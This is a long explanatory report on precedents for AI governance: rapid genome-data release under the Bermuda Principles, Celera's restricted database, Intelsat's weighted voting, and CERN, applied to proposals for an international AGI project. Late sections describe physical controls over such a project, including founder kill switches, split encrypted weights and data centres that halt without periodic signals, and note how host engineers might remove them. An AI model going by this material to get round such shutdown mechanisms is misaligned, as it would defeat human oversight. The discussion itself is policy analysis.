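The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, funded about 90 percent of the human sequencing. In February 1996, when 99 percent of the genome was still unsequenced, the Trust invited about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to coordinate the work. American rules from 1992 gave laboratories six months to release their data, which left time to check it and apply for patents. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the DNA of a worm, wanted data released much faster. Worm researchers had long shared unfinished results to catch mistakes and avoid duplicating work, as Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan recount in *The Bermuda Triangle* (2018).

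Sulston wrote the new rules for large sequencing centres, the Bermuda Principles, on a whiteboard:

- release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably each day;
- send finished sequence to the public databases immediately;
- make the whole human sequence free for both research and commercial development.

Rapid release also made it harder to patent genes. Companies had been applying for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody understood, but an applicant can't claim a sequence as new once it is public. Some drug companies welcomed this. Merck feared broad patents would obstruct its own research and had already paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours.

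Other scientists thought a day was too short to check whether a sequencing machine had worked properly. The *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996), from HUGO, an international association of geneticists, reports that all participants endorsed the rules. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist who boycotted the meeting, later doubted that even a majority had supported them.

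### How funders enforced the rule

Most people at the Bermuda meeting had no authority to bind their governments, so the rule depended on the funders. The Wellcome Trust made rapid release a condition of its funding in 1996, and the NIH did the same that April. American law allowed researchers to patent inventions made with public money, so the NIH could only discourage patents on raw sequence and monitor who applied for them. Laboratories also reserved parts of the genome to work on, and from 1997 they could reserve only about three times as much as they had released the year before.

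Germany's research ministry had promised eight companies early access to its data. Researchers could keep results confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access. In March 1997 American officials warned the ministry that if this policy continued, Germany would by definition not be taking part in the project. By the next year's meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. Japan received a milder letter in 1998 and later complied under an unwritten understanding. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept daily release.

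The rule was harder on some countries than others, because an American inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after publication, while a European generally could not. Governments accepted the rule because their scientists wanted to stay in the project, and because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the genome without them. This pressure to take part resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, except that a country outside the project could still download the data and would lose only its share of the work and the prestige.

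Laboratories often fell short of daily release. In 1997 some released data only quarterly, and Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the daily standard as largely an aspiration. The more important change was that scientists released data long before publishing papers about it.

### Celera's competing database

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter, an early critic of the Bermuda Principles, and his partners announced the company that became Celera. They planned to sequence the whole genome within three years, at a much lower cost than the public project. The public project first mapped the genome and then sequenced it piece by piece. Celera skipped the mapping, broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to reassemble them by matching their overlaps.

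Some Americans called for an end to federal funding. At a congressional hearing that June, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, cited the daily release of its data as a reason to keep the funding. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due by 2001. Both teams published drafts in February 2001. Celera's relied partly on the public project's data, which anyone could download.

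*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) describes Celera's terms. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but according to Venter they "didn't want to wait for it".

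### What the restrictions cost

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001 while the public project continued, so for up to two years some genes were available only on Celera's terms. Williams identified 1,682 of them, about 6 percent of all known genes. She compared them with 2,851 genes that became public in 2001 and looked at what scientists and companies had done with each gene by 2009.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Genes public from 2001 |
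|---|---|---|
| Average publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Linked to a trait or disease, at least tentatively | 40% | 56% |
| Linked with high certainty | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The unadjusted comparison suggests that the restrictions prevented about 1,400 publications and 40 diagnostic tests. But the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were probably less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001 and, in a further check, for its position in the genome. The gaps shrank but remained. She puts the overall shortfall at 20 to 30 percent, though the separate adjusted estimates range from 12 percent of the average for publications to a little over 20 percent for diagnostic tests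 and 35 percent for tentative links to a trait.

In her second method, she followed the same genes over time. Publications about a gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher through 2009. If scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications would have surged briefly and then fallen.

The third comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year, so the two groups were probably equally promising. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as the others, but scientists' knowledge of them did not catch up. In each year, the share of these genes with a known link to a trait was statistically indistinguishable from the 2002 group's share a year earlier. The extra year of restriction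 therefore seems to have caused a lasting delay of about a year in what scientists knew about these genes.

Celera's terms had this effect even though they were generous to academics. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A company seeking a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and might copy the idea.

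Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead, so total research may have fallen by less than the estimates suggest. Williams also does not judge whether Celera did more harm than good. If Celera's genes were typical, a 25 percent loss of research on 6 percent of genes is only about 1.5 percent of research on all genes. If competition from Celera led to the whole genome being sequenced a year or two sooner, the benefit could easily have been larger than that loss.

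### Why gene patents had a different effect

Williams later studied patents on human genes with Bhaven Sampat and found little sign of harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), they matched the gene sequences claimed in American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and also used the differences in leniency between patent examiners. Both methods suggested that on average gene patents had no important effect on later work.

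The two findings are compatible because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. A patent lets its owner sue people who use an invention without permission, but the patent document discloses the sequence, and academics can often keep working without being sued. Celera's contracts controlled the data itself, and users had to accept the terms before seeing it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. Individual patents can also do harm even when the average effect is near zero. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its patents on two breast-cancer genes to stop other American laboratories from offering tests. Still, the comparison suggests that an agreement on who may see and share data can matter more to later research than one on who owns the inventions.

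### What the Bermuda rule changed

Someone would have sequenced the human genome even without the Bermuda Principles. An investor tried to recruit Sulston and Waterston for a private effort in the early 1990s, and Celera had a draft by 2001. The Principles also had little effect on when it was sequenced, and competition probably had more. They affected who could use the data and on what terms, and therefore which genes scientists studied in the following years.

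The effect of the daily rule is harder to isolate. Under the earlier policy, American laboratories would still have released their data within six months, and Maxson Jones and colleagues note that the public project did not need daily release to beat Celera's planned quarterly schedule. Most of the benefit Williams measured could have come from any public project that released its data reasonably soon. The daily rule mattered more if it helped save the public project in 1998, when Collins used it to explain to Congress what the country would lose. Without that project, scientists might have depended on Celera's database for much longer than two years.

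### How the norm spread, and who objected

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 scientists, journal editors and database managers to Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Its report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), reaffirms the Bermuda Principles and extends rapid release to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to produce data or materials for everyone. Funders were to make free release a condition of their grants, and laboratories were to release data immediately. Users were to credit the laboratories and respect their wish to publish the first full analysis. Nobody could guarantee that users would respect this wish unless the data were restricted, so the report accepts occasional breaches as "a necessary risk". Later meetings extended the norm to data on proteins, though usually with rapid rather than daily release. Openness was also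 spreading in computing, where the physics laboratory CERN had put the World Wide Web's software in the public domain in 1993.

The norm has been harder to apply to DNA from identifiable people, especially when the DNA is linked to their medical records. In 2008 the NIH took even pooled genetic data off open websites after researchers showed how to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in the pool. Scientists now commonly have to apply for such data and promise not to identify anyone. These conditions slow research in some of the ways Celera's terms did, but they protect the people who supplied the DNA.

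With viruses and bacteria, the main dispute has been over what countries get in return for supplying samples. When scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus online in January 2020, vaccine developers could start within days, without waiting for a sample. But a country that gives its data away may have no claim on the resulting vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford.

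WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left this problem to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an organisation that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In Bermuda, two funders paid for nearly everything and could set the terms, but here the countries where outbreaks begin control the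 samples and can refuse to share them until they get a better offer.

Openness also carries more risk when the data is dangerous. Nobody can start an epidemic with the human genome, but in 2005 American scientists finished sequencing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and put the sequence in a public database. A government laboratory then used it to rebuild the live virus. The work helped to explain why the virus was so deadly, but it also showed that another well-equipped laboratory could rebuild it from the same data. Williams's results show that even a year of restricted access can do lasting harm. However, a funder can end a restriction that proves unnecessary, whereas nobody can recall a virus sequence or an AI model's weights once they have been published and copied.

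## Intelsat and the plans for a joint project to build AGI

The governments that founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, wanted it to have no competitors, unlike the public genome project, which had to compete with Celera. In 1964 they signed agreements to jointly own a single system of communications satellites for the whole world. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. William MacAskill has used it as the model for an international project to build AGI.

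### How Intelsat began and ended

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. The network seemed likely to bring a quicker victory, because the United States already led in communications satellites. Officials also hoped it would spread American influence in poorer countries.

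AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how the government intervened. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created a private company, COMSAT, to build such a system with other countries. Half its shares were for carriers such as AT&T and half for the public, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

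American officials negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. The negotiators signed interim agreements in August 1964 and left the harder questions for a later treaty. COMSAT launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. According to the historian David Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, it offered almost ten times the capacity of undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price. Intelsat achieved global coverage in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the moon landing.

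Definitive agreements that took effect in 1973 moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat's monopoly had depended partly on Western countries' reliance on American rockets, because a 1965 presidential memorandum barred launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, by 1979, and a regional satellite system soon followed. American deregulation in the 1980s let in more competitors, according to Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official. Fibre-optic cables then took over much of the telephone traffic. With the Cold War over, the richer members had little reason to keep an intergovernmental body, and they privatised Intelsat in 2001.

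### How the votes worked

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators based on forecasts of international telephone traffic. Forethought says the American share began at 60.1 percent and never fell below 50.5. But the treaty's annex gives the initial share as 61 percent (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). Later members could take at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent. If it had started at 60.1 percent, it could have fallen to 49.9, just below a majority.

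The United States could block any decision and could settle ordinary business alone. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, prices and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes on top of the American ones. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the members could not agree within 60 days.

Suppose the United States wanted to award a contract that every European member opposed. When Intelsat began, the United States had 61 votes, the Europeans had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 together. With those three on its side, the United States had 69.5 votes, four short of the 73.5 it needed. After 60 days the requirement fell to 69.5, so the Europeans could delay the contract but not block it. If Japan joined them, however, the United States would have only 67.5 votes and would lose.

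In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The definitive agreements then capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. American negotiators had expected to lose influence. They thought the early decisions mattered most, especially the choice of satellite, so they accepted less power later in exchange for control at the start.

### Whether Intelsat changed the satellites

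MacAskill and Hadshar think this early control changed the technology. AT&T's Telstar satellites flew at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so each ground station needed a costly antenna to track them, and a full system needed dozens of satellites. A geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay over one spot. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, ground antennas for geostationary satellites could be simpler and cheaper because they did not have to move, and one satellite could serve nearly half the Earth.

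Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Forethought concludes that, without the government's project, AT&T would probably have built a monopoly on medium-altitude satellites that served rich countries. Instead, Intelsat used geostationary satellites that poorer countries could also reach.

Whalen's history supports part of this. AT&T wanted a working system quickly, and COMSAT turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA for medium-altitude satellites before choosing a geostationary satellite from Hughes Aircraft. The 1962 act had left the choice of orbit open, according to SpaceNews, and putting a satellite in geostationary orbit was still extremely difficult. That year the military cancelled its own geostationary project, Advent, which many people took as proof that the idea had no future.

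But the design had support before COMSAT existed. By mid-1961 NASA was paying Hughes to develop Syncom, which reached geostationary altitude in 1963. Whalen also lists cost among COMSAT's reasons, and calls geostationary satellites "the only choice in 1965". AT&T might have started with medium-altitude satellites, but competitors or its own accountants would probably have pushed it to switch within some years. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before any other country signed. The first choice of orbit therefore owed more to an American law, an American company and NASA's research budget than to the international body.

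The claim that Intelsat widened access to satellites is easier to defend. Nigeria, Pakistan and Yemen all joined in 1965. Intelsat's rules required it to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. The benefits took time, since an early ground station could cost as much as $10 million. The preference for high orbits weakened in the 1990s, when Motorola backed Iridium, a network of 66 satellites about 400 miles up. Overall, Intelsat probably brought geostationary service forward by a few years and gave poorer countries better access for several decades.

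### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill set out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He presents it as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and expects many of its details to be wrong. He tentatively favours such a project, but is more confident that someone should have a detailed plan ready in case a shock suddenly changes what governments will accept.

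The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to join later. Ownership would be divided as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States;
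- 15 percent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal parts and half by population;
- 23 percent for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

Members would not train any AI model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, about 50 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they also stayed below the limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

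The larger training runs would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he wants the project far enough ahead that it could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment. The plan could therefore both speed up and delay AGI, and which effect would be larger depends on whether the project stopped when it should.

The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give allies influence over only a few decisions. As in Intelsat in 1964, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. But deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on its goals or choosing the company to build it would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

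Companies' shares carry no votes, so the United States could reach the two-thirds needed for a major decision by itself. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 percent, just enough. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares could vote, and the American 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of those. Only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would then restrain the United States, and the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves that requirement out. Negotiators could easily fix this, but it shows how much a small change in the wording could affect who controls the project.

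### Restricting some AI and paying for other kinds

A limit based only on computing power would also stop companies from training large models that might do a lot of good. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly that would cover only training runs that are both above the limit and meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, design chips or create something catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. He worries most about automated AI research, because it could speed up progress so much that nobody would have time to deal with the consequences.

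Governments would also pay for AI that helps people make decisions. MacAskill's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policy, works through ethical problems or finds treaties that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy any system that reaches a certain standard. They would even welcome a rival's use of some of these tools, since a treaty needs two willing governments. Companies could still earn money from most kinds of advanced AI, so they would have less reason to fight these rules than a general ban.

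MacAskill thinks inspectors could enforce this rule because few companies can afford very large training runs. They could test each model at intervals during training, or place supervisors inside the company. He compares the rule to the law against fraud, which works even though nobody can define every fraud beforehand. He acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, and that someone might retrain a permitted model until it gained a forbidden one.

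The line would be hard to draw, because software engineering is a large part of AI research. An AI that is very good at programming can help to build its successor, whatever its developer intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A rule against automating AI research would therefore restrict coding agents that companies already sell and use. The subsidies avoid this problem, because governments could start paying for better forecasting tools without agreeing on what to ban. But Dafoe's doubt applies here too, since companies may already be developing any tool that is clearly within reach.

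### An allied partnership or a company anyone can buy into

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could build on one another:

1. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, and later perhaps approve each run.
2. An international agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that countries enforced these rules.
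3. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop exports of advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified.
4. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier AI together.

All four plans depend on access to chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips or spread training across many sites.

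Belfield models the fourth institution on the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. Allies paid part of the cost and received work and aircraft in return, while the United States stayed in charge. He expects the American government to reject any system in which others could outvote it, so allies would be consulted but would have no votes, though they could still complain or leave. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

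He ranks the partnership against a purely private effort and a purely American one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the American effort on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and feasibility may matter more than all the other criteria, since the partnership has to get started before it can offer any of its other advantages.

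*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that builds on existing arrangements. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including China's, could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies could place data centres in several countries to make this promise believable.

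| | MacAskill | Belfield | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Member countries, with some companies | The United States, allies and companies | Shareholders anywhere |
| Who decides | Countries, by weighted vote | The United States, after consulting the others | The company, under the host country's laws |
| Who pays | Mainly governments | Governments and investors | Mainly investors |
| Other developers | Need approval for the largest training runs | Join the project later | May continue, or give way to one company |

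Bostrom argues that his model would be faster to set up than a new treaty organisation, need little public money and meet less resistance from AI companies. It would also give politicians and wealthy investors in many countries a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. He accepts that an Intelsat-style body might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because the United States would find it harder to tax their profits.

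Ownership would still be very unequal. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the current distribution of shares. By this measure, open investment is only slightly more equal than nationalisation, and most people in poor countries would own almost nothing in either case.

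Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's plan than the contrast between them suggests. The United States cast its 61 percent of the votes through COMSAT, a publicly traded company. MacAskill's plan could also have a listed company hold the American stake, which might make existing investors less hostile.

### Who would control a monopoly

All three plans allow for a single dominant developer, and MacAskill's would create one on purpose. He lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations when he compares his plan with well-regulated private companies. Several companies can check one another and give customers and employees somewhere else to go. A government project with no competitors would remove these protections just when the technology became most useful for controlling people.

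He replies that the likely alternative may be a project run by the United States alone. He argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand safeguards. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group of democracies is very unlikely to want this. This reasoning applies best to decisions that need broad agreement. On other decisions, the American government would decide alone, and the character of the other eight leaders would make little difference.

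For this reason MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants among countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

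If any one government could switch off the data centres, a single angry leader could stop the whole project. Bostrom describes a better arrangement, in which each country regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries acting together to halt the work. This mechanism would still have to survive an attempt by the host country's engineers to remove it from machines on their own soil. Forethought's earlier paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

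The promise to renegotiate raises the same difficulty. The treaty MacAskill proposes would be temporary, like the interim agreements of 1964, and members would replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up votes in 1973 partly because its technical lead was shrinking and it needed other countries to keep using the system. AGI might instead increase that lead, and the allies would then have to negotiate the permanent agreement when they had least to offer. They would do better to settle the important protections at the beginning.

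### The race with China

MacAskill expects a joint project to have a larger lead than a purely American one, and to use that lead to proceed more carefully. Bostrom cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016, which formally models the tradeoff between speed and safety. In a simple version, two teams each decide how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the fraction of the necessary work it has done.

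Let *d* be the leader's head start, measured so that 1 is the time needed for complete safety. Let *h* be how much the trailing team minds losing: 0 if it does not care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. If both teams know these numbers, then

chance that the winner's AI is safe = *d* / *h*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome if the leader wins is 0.4. The trailing team values that outcome at 0.5, so letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to it. The trailing team could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 as well. It therefore gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader did any more safety work, overtaking would become worthwhile, so the leader stops at 0.4.

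| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies are close together | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% |
| They merge, and the next rival is further behind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The merged project doubles its lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% |
| It doubles its lead, but the rival now fears total defeat | 0.4 | 1 | 40% |
| The lead stays at 0.2, but the rival gets a share of the benefits | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% |

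The second row supports a monopoly, since a monopoly removes the closest competitor. The fourth row is an argument against building one in a way that frightens China, because doubling the lead achieves nothing if it also doubles the rival's hostility. Sharing the benefits can do as much good as a larger lead. The model shows no more than this. It assumes that the winner takes everything, that safety always reduces speed, and that both sides know how far apart they are, whereas Rendall and colleagues stress how badly people measure AI capabilities. Theft of the leader's models would also shrink the lead suddenly.

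MacAskill's plan would make China less hostile in some ways and more hostile in others. China could buy shares, and even as an outsider it could receive profits and promises about its sovereignty. But to get these it would have to give up training frontier AI, and it would not have a founder's vote. If it refused, it would lose all AI trade with the members. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that a coalition that excluded China would still worry it less than an American project would, because the United States could hardly persuade its allies and several companies to secretly join a surprise attack. The coalition could also show China edited versions of its safety assessments.

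Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to defeat, war or a loss of human control over AI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, a large allied project meant to win such a race could start one. The order of steps therefore matters. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of his five phases, after the partnership has absorbed its competitors, so China would watch it grow for years before receiving any firm assurance. Offering China terms at the start, as MacAskill suggests, seems safer, though China might still refuse them.

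Intelsat offers little guidance for a joint AGI project because it never faced a serious rival. The Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites and mostly needed links within its own territory. Its competing network, Intersputnik, opened in the early 1970s and stayed small. By contrast, China has a large AI industry and strong reasons to want the technology for itself.

### Whether governments could still set one up

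In 1962 the American government controlled every rocket that could put an American satellite into orbit, so AT&T could not launch anything without its help. The government also acted before AT&T had any paying satellite customers. It hurried because new Atlantic cables planned for 1966 might have made satellites unprofitable. Forethought notes that, by contrast, private companies own almost all the specialised chips used for AI and lead its development.

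Governments would also have to pay far more. The 1964 treaty put the cost of Intelsat's satellites at $200 million, or around $2 billion in today's money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, 500 times as much, and doubts that governments could easily put so much into one project. Belfield thinks that buying the leading companies would cost trillions, and that seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition.

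Both therefore want to hire the companies instead of replacing them. Governments could offer larger training runs than any company could afford, guaranteed orders for chips, and faster permits for power stations. AT&T accepted a similar bargain when it lost its separate global system but was allowed to buy into COMSAT. Bostrom doubts that AI companies would be satisfied with contract work when they could build AGI on their own. They have more to lose than AT&T did, since satellites were a side business for AT&T.

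The allies have more influence than they had in the 1960s. The United States needed little foreign technology to build satellites, but it now relies on Taiwan for the most advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. MacAskill suggests that the other founders first form a group and then negotiate with Washington, threatening to withhold supplies or start their own "Airbus for AGI". Belfield sees a weakness in this threat, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. The allies' influence will also shrink if the United States learns to make the chips itself, or once it has bought enough of them.

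MacAskill agrees that countries would be unlikely to make such demands today. He thinks they might once their leaders believed AGI was close and that whoever built it first could leave everyone else powerless. A sudden change in their views would make a prepared plan more valuable. It would also leave less time to negotiate than the two years Intelsat's founders needed, and the companies would be further ahead by then.

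## CERN and the proposals for a shared AI research hub

MacAskill's project would need a monopoly on the most powerful AI, so the leading governments and companies would have to agree to it. A few countries could start a shared research hub without that agreement, because it would work alongside other laboratories. Its proponents usually model it on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. The phrase "CERN for AI" goes back to at least 2017. On 2 December 2026, seven European governments announced a joint AI laboratory.

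### Why twelve states shared a laboratory

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, which had the money and the machines. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi stayed. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, he had decided against fission research in 1942 to keep out of the war. In 1946 Enrico Fermi offered him a professorship in Chicago, but Amaldi refused because he was shocked by Fermi's new secrecy, which was apparently for military reasons. He and a colleague then tried to rebuild Italian physics on a tight budget while talented people kept leaving.

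A much larger project might have kept physicists in Europe, but no European country could afford one to rival the American or Soviet laboratories. Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a European association of AI laboratories, write that CERN's founders also saw physics as a way to recover economically and secure their independence. Chatham House likewise describes the aim as doing fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford.

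CERN's founding treaty ruled out military work and required CERN to publish its results. Each member pays according to its national income. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. Because the treaty commits members to pay, CERN can plan machines that take decades to build.

American physicists had no such guarantee for their Superconducting Super Collider, because Congress set its budget year by year. The collider would have been almost three times as powerful as CERN's largest machine, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider the following year, and physicists used it to confirm the existence of the Higgs boson in 2012. The American project had also run far over budget, so the funding rules were not the only difference between the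 two.

CERN probably had less effect on what physicists discovered than on where they worked. Brookhaven, an American laboratory, had an accelerator of similar power running within a year of CERN's first large one, and its physicists made several of the most important discoveries of the 1960s. Without CERN, Europeans would have read about these results or moved abroad to take part. European universities also recovered as their economies grew, so CERN was not the only reason scientists stayed. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, says that CERN employs about 70 percent of the world's leading particle physicists. This is an exaggeration, since CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff and universities employ most of the researchers who use its machines.

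CERN had scientific rivals but no commercial ones. In 1952, physicists at Brookhaven found a much better way to focus a particle beam and explained it to visitors from CERN, who redesigned their own accelerator around it. A weapons laboratory, or a company that sold products based on the idea, would hardly have shared it. Particle physics offered prestige but almost nothing to sell, and its results had no military use that governments needed to hide. An AI hub would have to deal with both commercial competition and military secrecy from the start.

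### How the Web became free

CERN's largest effect on technology, the World Wide Web, was an accident. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer there, proposed it in 1989 to help physicists find one another's documents. By early 1993 the Web was competing with Gopher, a menu-based system from the University of Minnesota, and the university had just announced that it would charge some users for its server software. On 30 April CERN put the Web's basic software in the public domain, so anyone could use, change or sell it without paying.

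Many developers chose the Web over Gopher. New sites attracted readers, and a larger audience encouraged people to build more sites, as in Arthur's market. A free release at that moment could therefore have a large effect, though it was not the only cause. Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois that came out the same year, made the Web more attractive by showing pictures on the same page as text.

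Somebody would have built a worldwide system of linked documents without CERN. Companies such as CompuServe and America Online were already selling access to closed networks, and one of these, or a version of Gopher with licence fees, might have become the main system. CERN's decision to make the Web free to use mostly affected the terms on which people could use and build on the technology, and those terms have lasted for more than thirty years. Nobody founded CERN to create the Web, and Berners-Lee left in 1994 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he set up the body that maintains the Web's standards. The founders of an AI hub can copy the habit of publishing that made the Web possible, though they can't plan for a similar accident.

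### One phrase for many plans

In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in the *New York Times*. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems, while companies worked on what suited their business and had little reason to share their results. He thought an international laboratory could make its results a public good. The next year European researchers founded the association now called Cairne and adopted the phrase "CERN for AI".

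By 2023 many people wanted such a body for a different purpose, AI safety. Shortly before Britain's AI summit that year, Marcus welcomed the interest in a "CERN for AI Safety" in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* and argued that the existing ways of controlling AI models were inadequate. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the idea a third purpose, helping Europe lead in AI innovation. She promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN".

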